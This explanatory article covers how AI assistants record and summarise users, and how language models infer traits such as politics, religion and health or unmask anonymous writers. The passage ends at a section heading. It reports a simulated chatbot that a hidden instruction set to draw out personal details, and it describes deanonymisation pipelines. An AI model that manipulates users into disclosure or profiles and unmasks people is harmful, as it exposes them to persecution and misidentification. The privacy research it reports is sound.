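# Surveillance and weaponisation risks of AI systems that hold personal profiles of users

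## What AI assistants record about their users

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of its input. The model runs on the company's computers, not the user's, so the company (the provider) receives every question and keeps most of them. People ask about tax forms, code and recipes, as well as symptoms, debts, marriages and faith. The conversation log is the stored text of a user's prompts and the system's replies, together with account details and times. A profile is the set of facts and guesses about one user that a system stores, or can produce on request from that log.

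Providers keep these records to run the service, improve their models and, in some cases, choose advertisements. The worry is that a government looking for its critics, or an employer looking for troublesome or costly staff, could use the same records against users. How far they could do so depends first on what the records contain.

### The layers of stored data

The most basic records are account details. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, in the version of 10 September 2026, lists name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also lists IP address (the number of an internet connection), device identifiers, the time of each request and a rough location. A user who connects a phone's address book uploads it, including the entries of people who have never used ChatGPT. For users on the Free and Go plans, OpenAI also records interests shown in ads, and it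 may receive information from advertisers about purchases. Any large web shop holds much of this data, but here it links conversations to a named person with a bank card.

AI assistants also record prompts and replies, along with any files, photos and recordings the user adds. As of summer 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also covers other material that Gemini generates, including chat summaries, "personalized insights" and the model's intermediate reasoning steps. Before storing a user's location, Google blurs it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, but this does not remove street names that users include in their prompts.

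Memory, the notes a system carries from one chat to the next, is a separate kind of record and is covered more fully below. Systems also record inferred traits and scores, which users rarely see. OpenAI estimates users' ages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier chats that bear on suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and apart from ordinary memory. Anthropic's automated systems score chats for rule violations, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for a flagged chat and seven for its score, so the score can be kept five years longer than the chat. OpenAI states in its privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but that commitment does not bind anyone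 else who obtains the log.

The newest layer comes from agents, assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and need access to the user's data to do so. The Gemini phone app can collect call and message logs, contacts and the content of the screen. Gemini Spark, a Google agent in beta, works through a remote browser and processes the cookies that keep its user signed in to websites. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google vice-president Josh Woodward (2026) described asking Gemini for his licence plate number at a tyre shop, which it read from a picture in his photo library. Users have to turn on this link between Gemini and their other Google apps. Woodward also noted that Gemini can draw the wrong conclusion from personal data. For example, it might infer from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a man loves golf, when he goes there for his son.

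### From separate chats to a lasting profile

A language model retains nothing from one chat to the next, so a memory feature adds notes about the user to the context, the text the model works from. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how the source of those notes has changed since 2024. The first version, in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and works out what to carry forward. The 2026 version is based on that process and also keeps the notes up to date. Once July has passed, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore to say that the user went, without anyone asking it to.

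In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT to print the summary it held about him and published the answer, lightly redacted. The summary placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, based on chats about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. Although ChatGPT was not his main assistant at the time, the summary covered his programming interests at length, his cooking, and his habit of checking one source against another. It also included the name on his account, his device, the local hour, the age of the account (237 weeks) and ratings of his recent messages, with 25% rated "good interaction quality" and 7% bad. He had first noticed the feature when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a Half Moon Bay sign in the background.

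*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of them, 2,050 in all. It wrote 96% of those entries without an explicit request to remember something.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, label the entries. It found personal data in 28% of them and "special category" data in 7%. The latter is the legal term for matters such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, which European law protects more strictly. Of the 65 users, 54% had at least one special-category entry. These percentages are rough, because human annotators agreed with the model's labels on these legal categories only 73% of the time. Health made up 61% of the special-category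 entries, political opinion 2% and religion 1%. The last two amount to a handful of entries in the whole collection, so someone searching for dissenters could have read few users' politics directly from these memory lists.

Most entries stayed close to what users had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weak entries, ChatGPT noted that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. That's a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else, and the note doesn't mention this uncertainty.

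A larger but rougher audit found a similar pattern. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, had a model label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found about 65% of them mundane, such as a coding project or a preference for short answers. Explicit requests accounted for 0.6%. More than one user in four had memories with identifying details of other people, such as children, spouses, colleagues and former partners, none of whom had consented. Garimella also points out that harmless details can identify someone when combined. For example, a home in Berlin, a senior data engineering job at SAP and a pregnant wife called Maria together probably identify one man.

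Both audits examined the older list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory that the company introduced in 2026 can draw on more sources, including past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The summary that users can inspect can include sensitive information they have shared, but it may leave out details that the system can still use.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memories by topic during a chat, by default on personal plans. It leaves out health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it leaves out immigration status, criminal history and government ID numbers even if they do. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes how Claude's chat and its task-running agent, Cowork, share the same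 memory. These exclusions safeguard the profile, but they don't remove the user's original question from the log.

### Retention and deletion

The rules for personal accounts differ between providers. The table draws on the providers' 2026 pages, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Google's rules are as of July.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
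|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Stay until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | The user can delete them at any time |
| After the user deletes a chat | Leaves OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, detached from the account | Leaves Anthropic's storage within 30 days, with exceptions |
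| Private mode | Temporary chat: OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Temporary chat: 72 hours | Incognito chat: outside history, memory and model training |
| Memories from a deleted chat | Saved memories remain | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise replies | Memories remain |

User data is kept by default, and deleting it takes some work. To remove a single fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the chat, the saved memory and an uploaded file, and disconnect an app. Disconnecting the app doesn't remove its data from chats that already used it. Switching memory off doesn't delete the chat log either, and OpenAI warns that if the user switches it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from the remaining chats. For anyone worried about a hostile reader, deleting the log therefore matters most, because a profile can be rebuilt from it.

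All three companies make broad exceptions to their deletion schedules. They keep data longer for security or legal reasons, and a court order can override the schedule altogether. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years in de-identified form. This means the company has removed the link to the account, but the text may still reveal who wrote it. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers them.

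### Compared with a search history, an inbox and a diary

Conversation logs add detail to the personal records that interested governments and employers long before chatbots. A search history shows what someone looked up, usually in a few words, but not why. A chat prompt often includes the reason, because users get better answers when they explain their situation. Email accounts reveal who knows whom better than chat logs do, but people hold things back in emails because they are writing to a particular recipient. A diary is closest in tone to a chat log, but it is typically kept in a private place, and an assistant can draw out more detail by asking follow-up questions.

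The bigger novelty is that the system condenses the record. Willison allowed that Facebook, Google and the credit agencies may hold far more about him, but asked whether any of them had ever shipped a feature that turns it into a readable account. Dash and colleagues similarly contrast advertising profiles, which sort people into broad interest groups, with ChatGPT's memories, which record an individual's goals, intentions and beliefs. Someone who seized a search history used to have to read thousands of lines. A language model removes most of that work, even if the provider never switched on a memory feature. Dash and colleagues trained small models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and ran them over the donated prompts. The resulting notes contained much that the real ones lacked, and between 32% and 35% of them included personal data, compared with 28% of the real ones.

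In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier responded to Willison's summary by predicting that language models will open "a whole new world of intimate surveillance". The summary is evidence for the "intimate" part, but surveillance also requires someone other than the user to read it.

The comparison is also getting out of date, because once a user connects Gmail, Photos and a browser to an assistant, it can use their inbox and search history to build the same profile.

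### An invented user and the basic terms

Samira, who does not exist, is a laboratory technician in a large city. Over one month she asks her assistant four things.

| What she asks | What she states | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time is sunset prayer today? (most days) | Nothing about herself | She is a practising Muslim | She plans shifts around colleagues who pray |
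| My work visa runs out in March. How early can I renew it? | She has a work visa that expires in March | Her right to stay may depend on her job | She is drafting the question for a friend |
| Which streets will Saturday's march take? | Nothing about herself | She will join it and shares its cause | She needs to drive across town |
| Can my employer ask for a doctor's note after two days of sick leave? | She has an employer | She is ill | She is settling an argument at work |

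A disclosure is personal information that the user states outright, such as Samira's visa, while an inference is something a model derives from text that does not state it, such as her religion. A keyword search of her log for "Muslim" or "protester" would find nothing, yet her four questions together suggest that she is a foreign worker who is religious, supports a cause and may have a health problem. With Claude's default settings, none of those traits should enter her memory file, but the questions would remain in her log.

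Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people to learn about, influence or control them. For example, a police unit might collect every prompt that mentions a particular march. Weaponisation is the use of a record against the person it describes, such as when an employer reads a question an employee asked an AI assistant about sick leave and decides not to renew her contract because of it.

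Four more terms describe how well a search for people works. Suppose the police unit searches the logs of 100,000 users for those who will join the march. Of these users, 1,000 will join. The search flags 2,000 users, 800 of whom will join.

- The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who do belong to it: 800 of 2,000, or 40%.
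- Recall is the share of the group that the search finds: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1: here 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

The list contains 1,200 people who were never going to march. If Samira only wanted to drive across town, she may well be one of them.

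## Inferring views and group membership that users never stated

Samira never told her assistant that she was Muslim, that she was ill or that she sympathised with a march. A language model could still guess all three, because what people ask about, what they like and how they write correlate with their beliefs, health and politics. How often such guesses are right depends on the trait, how much text the model gets and who wrote it.

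### Why ordinary text gives traits away

A model can interpret some cues using only general knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit comment whose writer complains of getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

Other cues are only statistical. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that American Democrats on Reddit bring up Taylor Swift and electric vehicles more than Republicans do, so mentioning either is slight evidence that an American user is a Democrat. Such links arise because people befriend others like themselves, live near them and pick up their habits. Language is also a cue, since someone who writes to an assistant in Portuguese probably doesn't live in Pakistan.

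In learning to continue text plausibly, a language model also learns which topics, opinions and phrases tend to occur together. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT a user's positions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, then asked it about other subjects. It mentioned the economy and local matters more often when the positions sounded Republican, and democracy and global matters more often when they sounded Democratic. Because ChatGPT was told the positions explicitly, this is evidence that a model extends known views to new subjects, but not that it can discover hidden ones.

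Researchers were predicting personal traits from digital traces long before chatbots. Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2015 that used Facebook Likes to predict private traits and personality, and others that used browsing histories and music collections. The 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data to target voters, made the public aware of the danger. These older methods required data on many people whose traits were already known, and someone with the skill to train a predictor on it. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that an off-the-shelf language model could make such predictions with just a prompt.

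"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" (2023) tested whether models could infer eight attributes from what people wrote in 520 public Reddit profiles: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Compared with labels assigned by hand, the best models' first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. They cost roughly a hundredth as much as human readers and took about a 240th of the time. The paper also simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to steer the conversation towards personal details, and found that models available at the time could already do this.

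The 85% figure measures how closely a model matches a careful human reader, not how much it could find out about a random person. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal things about themselves, and they scored the models only on attributes that a human labeller had worked out. They had 1,184 labels out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The eight attributes did not include politics, religion or health.

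### Political leaning from forum posts

Lee and colleagues tested whether party affiliation could be inferred. On Debate.org, they found 3,511 users who had named their party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, and collected their 22,265 arguments. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers picked people whose comments were well received in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and used the forum as the label. To check these labels, five of the researchers guessed the party behind 50 such comments and were right 85% of the time on average. The final Reddit sample had 1,992 users. For each user, the researchers gathered up to 100 recent comments, removed those from the two partisan forums, and joined the rest into one text for each remaining forum.

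GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that people can run on their own machines, classified single texts as "Republican" or "Democratic" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, while Llama reached 0.62 and 0.53. Random guessing would give 0.5, so a single text is weak evidence. But GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the texts where it was most confident, and no better than chance where it was least confident.

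Older kinds of classifier, trained on the same data, did almost as well as GPT-4o on single non-political texts. Their best scores were 0.61 on Debate.org and 0.58 on Reddit, compared with 0.62 and 0.61 for GPT-4o. The practical difference is that GPT-4o needed no labelled examples.

### Adding texts together

A log holds many texts by the same person, so weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose a model judges 25 texts by one user, has a 62% chance of being right about each, and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the final answer has about an 89% chance of being right. This is the probability that at least 13 of the 25 judgements are right, which is the sum, for k from 13 to 25, of C(25, k) × 0.62^k × 0.38^(25−k), where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k texts out of 25.

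The real gain is smaller. In a test on half of the Reddit sample, where users had about 23 texts each, majority voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.63 to 0.73. (The two parties are equally common in this sample, so F1 and accuracy are close enough to compare.)

The likely reason is that the errors are not independent, because the same person wrote all the texts. Suppose a model classifies 73% of texts correctly for two thirds of users, but only 40% for the remaining third, who write in ways it associates with the other party. The average is still 62%. Majority voting over 25 texts per user gives the right answer for 99% of the first group and 15% of the second, or about 71% overall. For someone in the second group, such as a Democrat who writes mostly about hunting and pickup trucks, a longer record makes the wrong answer more likely.

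Lee and colleagues compared majority voting with two methods that use the model's confidence. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores for the same half of the Reddit sample. For the non-political column, they first filtered out anything resembling political text.

| Method | How it works | Non-political text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single text | One judgement on one text | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer across a user's texts | 0.61 | 0.73 |
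| Confidence-weighted | Confident answers count for more | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Maximum confidence | A majority vote among only the most confident answers | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Across the full Reddit sample, the maximum-confidence method used an average of 2.4 texts per user and ignored the other 20 or so. Most of what people write is useless for this kind of inference. A long log is dangerous mainly because it is more likely to contain two or three passages that reveal the writer's views or group membership.

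The paper's best-known result is a higher F1 score, 0.80, from non-political Reddit text for all users and without the extra filter. But GPT-4o sorted the forums by their descriptions and classed AskLibertarians, MarchAgainstNazis and climateskeptics as non-political, so the filtered score of 0.72 is a better guide to what innocuous text reveals. On Debate.org, the score for non-political arguments was 0.69 without the filter and 0.67 with it.

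### Which topics reveal most

Politics was the most revealing topic, with a score of 0.75 on Debate.org and 0.83 on Reddit. On Debate.org, religion followed at 0.74, then science at 0.70 and health at 0.69. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed least. Guesses were generally better when a topic's vocabulary was closer to that of politics, or when more of the people discussing it also discussed politics.

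The same pattern held for individual words. GPT-4o had low confidence on texts containing "penny", "foods" or "car", and high confidence on those containing "tax", "climate", "Tesla" or "boomer". Both parties use some of the most useful words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally. Counting these words would not help tell the parties apart, so the model must also be using the words around them.

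It's hard to know how far these results carry over to chatbot users. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. But the people in the study had declared a party or won applause in a partisan forum, and they were writing to persuade or entertain others. A chatbot user may just want advice about a rash, without discussing health policy. The models' task was also easier because there were only two possible answers, equally common, and no independents or non-voters. All the text was in English and concerned US politics.

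### ChatGPT histories from four countries

Real conversation logs are a better test. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and their age, gender and country. The main analysis covers 1,057 users.

Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, found that users had disclosed personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. The median user revealed something within the first 14% of their history. Jobs and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, religion 3%, political views 1.5% and sexual orientation 0.1%. The 34.5% figure may be too high, because the sorting prompt had the model assume that whatever users ask about concerns them. A question about sick leave would therefore count as personal even if the user only wanted to settle an argument.

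Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and had the same model guess users' traits from the rest. Its weighted F1 scores, which average each group's score in proportion to its size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For the typical user whose country or gender the model got right, it needed only the first 5% of the history, roughly 50 messages on average, to settle on the answer.

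The country score is the highest but perhaps the least surprising. The filter's instructions did not mention place of residence, so it may have kept a question about rent in Lagos or a price in rupees. Brazilians could also be identified because they wrote in Portuguese. Gender is more interesting because the model had to rely on topics and style, and its errors there were very uneven.

### Who gets misjudged

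| Group | Users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not identify any of the users aged 45 or over as being that old. Of its about 200 wrong guesses about country, 113 were the United States or the United Kingdom.

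Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with young people. A model's explanations don't always reflect how it reached its answer, but these were consistent with its errors. The model is likely to classify a Pakistani woman who asks about Linux in good English as an American man.

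When the text holds no clear signal, the model defaults to the kind of person it associates with the topic, so it is more often right about people who fit that default than about people who don't. Average scores hide this difference. For the 212 Indian users in a second test, the gender score was 0.88, but the model correctly identified only 53% of the women. The score was high because 174 of the 212 users were men.

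A wrong inference can protect someone from a search, but it can also put them on a list where they don't belong, usually without their knowledge. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their histories. Most participants were more curious than upset, but most also found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, sometimes because it was wrong or distorted and sometimes because it was right but they did not want the system to have it.

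Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found the same reliance on defaults in a newer model, Kimi K2.6. They gave it one conversation from each of 1,500 people in 75 countries, mostly about values or controversial subjects, and asked it to infer seven traits. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. It guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often. The researchers ran Kimi without its step-by-step reasoning mode, which may have lowered its accuracy, but the main difference from Zaman and Garimella's test is probably that Kimi had one conversation per person rather than months of them.

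### Religion, health, sexuality and immigration status

These traits matter most to someone looking for members of a disadvantaged group, but the evidence on them is thinner. The results on religion conflict. In Zaman and Garimella's Indian group, the model scored 0.71 from ChatGPT logs and 0.83 from the same people's YouTube searches, which contained prayers and devotional texts. They give no baseline for religion, so it's unclear how much of that score comes from guessing that an Indian user is Hindu. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' test, Kimi scored 0.59 on religion, slightly below the 0.60 it would have got by always naming the largest group, and it also fell short of that baseline on ethnicity. The difference makes sense if religion shows up in particular requests, such as Samira's request for prayer times, which a log may contain and a single conversation usually won't.

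*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the most detailed study on inferring health and sexuality, uses invented conversations. Wang, Keedy and colleagues took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person in a chat about their mental health. Another model, GPT-5.4, then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes. It offered guesses for nine of them on average, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It inferred past or present mental health conditions in nearly every chat, with 95% accuracy, and whether the person had received counselling in the past year with 92% accuracy.

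GPT-5.4 guessed sexual orientation in 43 of the 240 chats and was right in 93% of those. Most adults are heterosexual, though, so a model that always answered "straight" would also have been right in most cases. Wang and colleagues don't report how many gay or bisexual people the model recognised, which is the number a persecutor would care about. The model never guessed at pregnancy in the invented chats, but it did in 28% of the real counselling transcripts the researchers used for comparison. Nobody could check those guesses, because the transcripts came without profiles.

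The invented users revealed about as many attributes as real clients did, but they talked much more about their depression and distress and gave away less about their age, sex and education. The study therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about those other attributes. People who start a conversation about their mental health have also, in a sense, already disclosed the most important information.

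Models can also get a user's sexuality wrong. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who told a model her gender but nothing about her orientation. The model responded as though she had come out as bisexual and treated her whole problem as one about sexual identity. This is one case among 450 responses, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is, but in a country that punishes homosexuality, a stored guess like this could endanger a straight woman too.

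None of these studies tested immigration status. Country of residence does not establish it, since an undocumented worker and a citizen can live on the same street. Inference may also matter less here than for other traits, because someone with a visa problem has to describe it to get useful help, as Samira did. A search of the log would find her question without inference.

### When models could not tell someone's politics

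Political views were among the hardest traits to infer from real chat logs. In Zaman and Garimella's Indian group, the model had to predict whether each user preferred the ruling party, the main opposition or another party at the 2024 election. It scored only 0.52 from ChatGPT logs, and 0.46 or below from Google and YouTube histories.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students ask a chatbot their usual questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics including coursework, recipes, travel and health. Two models then each wrote a paragraph describing each student's political views based on these conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's description was rated at least somewhat accurate by 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 71%. Some students may have rated the descriptions too highly, since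 a vague paragraph about someone's politics is easy to agree with.

In many of the other cases the models declined to guess, and they did so far more often for politics than for personality. The researchers think this is because the chats contained little about politics. People who use an assistant mostly for things like homework and cooking may therefore be less exposed. But these models were allowed to answer that they could not tell, whereas Lee and colleagues' prompt allowed only two answers. Anyone searching a chat log could write a prompt that forces the same kind of choice.

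## Identifying the person behind an anonymous text or account

A searcher has to know who someone is to use a guess about their politics against them. An ordinary conversation log identifies the person because it belongs to a named account. But many people write under pseudonyms, and companies may remove names from logs before studying or sharing them. Re-identification means attaching a real name to such a text or account.

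An anonymous writer can be identified by matching facts they reveal, such as a profession, a home town or a former employer, with named records. Stylometry instead identifies authors from their habits of wording and sentence structure. Language models often combine the two methods. Stylometry needs other writing by the same person, but matching facts can identify someone who has published nothing else, for example through a LinkedIn page that lists their career.

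### Why anonymity used to hold

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population. These three details have roughly two billion possible combinations, and the US then had fewer than 300 million people, so most people shared their combination with no one else.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2006 that tastes can also identify people. Netflix had published its customers' film ratings without their names, and they linked some of those customers to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method compared lists of ratings and gave more weight to obscure films, because a match on a popular film is weaker evidence that two lists belong to the same person. AOL released its users' search logs the same year, and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) lists that release among the real-world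 incidents that illustrated the risk.

Pseudonymous forum accounts nevertheless stayed fairly safe. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the effort needed to identify their owners. Older attacks needed data in tables, such as film ratings, rather than free text like forum posts. A skilled investigator could work by hand instead, but this was only worthwhile for important targets.

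Language models can read the posts and don't need a specially designed algorithm to identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on identifying anonymous Netflix customers. In the hardest version of the task, which provided the least information about each customer, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

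### Matching facts with language models

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It gave no name for most of the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

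They then built a more systematic version with four stages. A language model extracts revealing details from a person's text, a search finds the most similar profiles in a large collection, a model reasons about which of these is the best match, and a final step estimates how confident the system should be, so that the searcher can trade recall for precision by ignoring doubtful matches.

Lermen and colleagues tested this by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table shows how many they found when they limited the matches they accepted so that 90% or 99% were correct.

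| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching, adapted to careers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extraction, search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, most of the gain comes from the reasoning stage. Similarity alone can narrow 89,000 accounts to a shortlist, but it is poor at distinguishing the right person from a colleague with a very similar career.

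This test also started with a known person and looked for their pseudonymous account, as an employer or a police force might want to. Adding more candidate accounts made the search only somewhat harder. With 1,000 candidates, the system found 68% of people at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it found 55%. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 45% with a million candidates, but they haven't tested this.

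The amount of text matters more. In another experiment, the system tried to link each user's activity in one Reddit forum to their activity in others, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### How far these results carry over

The main weakness of the study by Lermen and colleagues is selection bias, which they acknowledge. Researchers can check an answer only for people whose identity they already know, and someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page was probably not trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues expect the edited profiles to be much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so 67% is not an estimate for the average user.

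They argue that precision should carry over better, because a well-calibrated system has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary people. That depends on how many of the people it searches for can be found at all. In the LinkedIn test everyone had an account in the collection. In general,

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people searched for who do have an account there, T is the share of those people the system matches correctly, W is the share of them it matches to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without an account whom it matches to somebody anyway. Suppose T is 45% and both W and F are 0.5%. If everyone has an account, precision is 99%. If only one person in 100 does, it falls to 47%, and more than half of the matches are wrong.

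When few users have a match, a searcher can limit false matches by accepting only the surest ones. In an experiment that linked Reddit users' older and newer comments, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system would still find 9% of the true matches at 90% precision if only one in 10,000 users had one. To do that, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the users who had no match. They tested 5,000 such users, far too few to measure an error rate that low, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

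Anthropic published 125 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked scientists how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. It named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them. They had to judge the matches by hand, and they say the true accuracy cannot be fully verified.

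Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who were not scientists. Because a model may name different people on different runs, they counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists were easier to identify than other workers because a description of a research project often leads to a published paper. Some of the 43 names may be wrong, and the small model used for most of the search may have missed people a stronger one would find.

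Wen and Li also generated 822 invented interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so that they could check the models' guesses against known answers. The best models identified just under half of the people. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because a whole cast shares the same film credit. Three models could identify between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

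### Recognising the writer

A model may have learned how a particular person writes. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of her unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series into the newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. Claude named her, as she reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026). ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both prolific bloggers.

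Piper had switched memory off and used a private mode. She got the same answer on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's developer interface, which bypasses the chat app. Claude also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel.

Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. But when she tried a passage that a close friend had posted in a private chat channel, Claude named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Further passages produced the names of other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from those around them. A near miss like this could give an investigator a useful lead, but the person named would be suspected of writing something they had not written.

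Others soon tried it on themselves. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Werdmüller gave Claude a few paragraphs from his essay about social media, using an account with no connection to him. Claude named him, citing several subjects he often writes about together. It could not identify him from a passage of his short fiction. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, an online index, lists several similar reports from 2026. People Claude fails to recognise have less reason to publish the result, so these reports don't show how often Claude succeeds.

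Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* called the results "anecdata", and its readers objected more specifically that the models might be identifying writers mostly from their subject matter, as in Werdmüller's essay. The models' explanations don't settle this. Piper found many of them absurd, such as a claim that members of the effective altruism movement famously love the film she had reviewed.

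The other objection was that the system might have had access to the user's identity, which can happen. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the user's email address in the text the model works from. One reader of Piper's article at first got only wrong names, and realised that Claude was taking most of them from a list of favourite writers in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. Piper's own checks make it unlikely that access to her identity explains her results.

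Techdirt also recalled that the journalist John Carreyrou got disappointing results from an older kind of computer stylometry when he was searching for Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. He then turned to a more manual analysis of vocabulary, hyphenation and spelling, and settled on the computer scientist Adam Back, who denies being Nakamoto.

### A controlled test of current models

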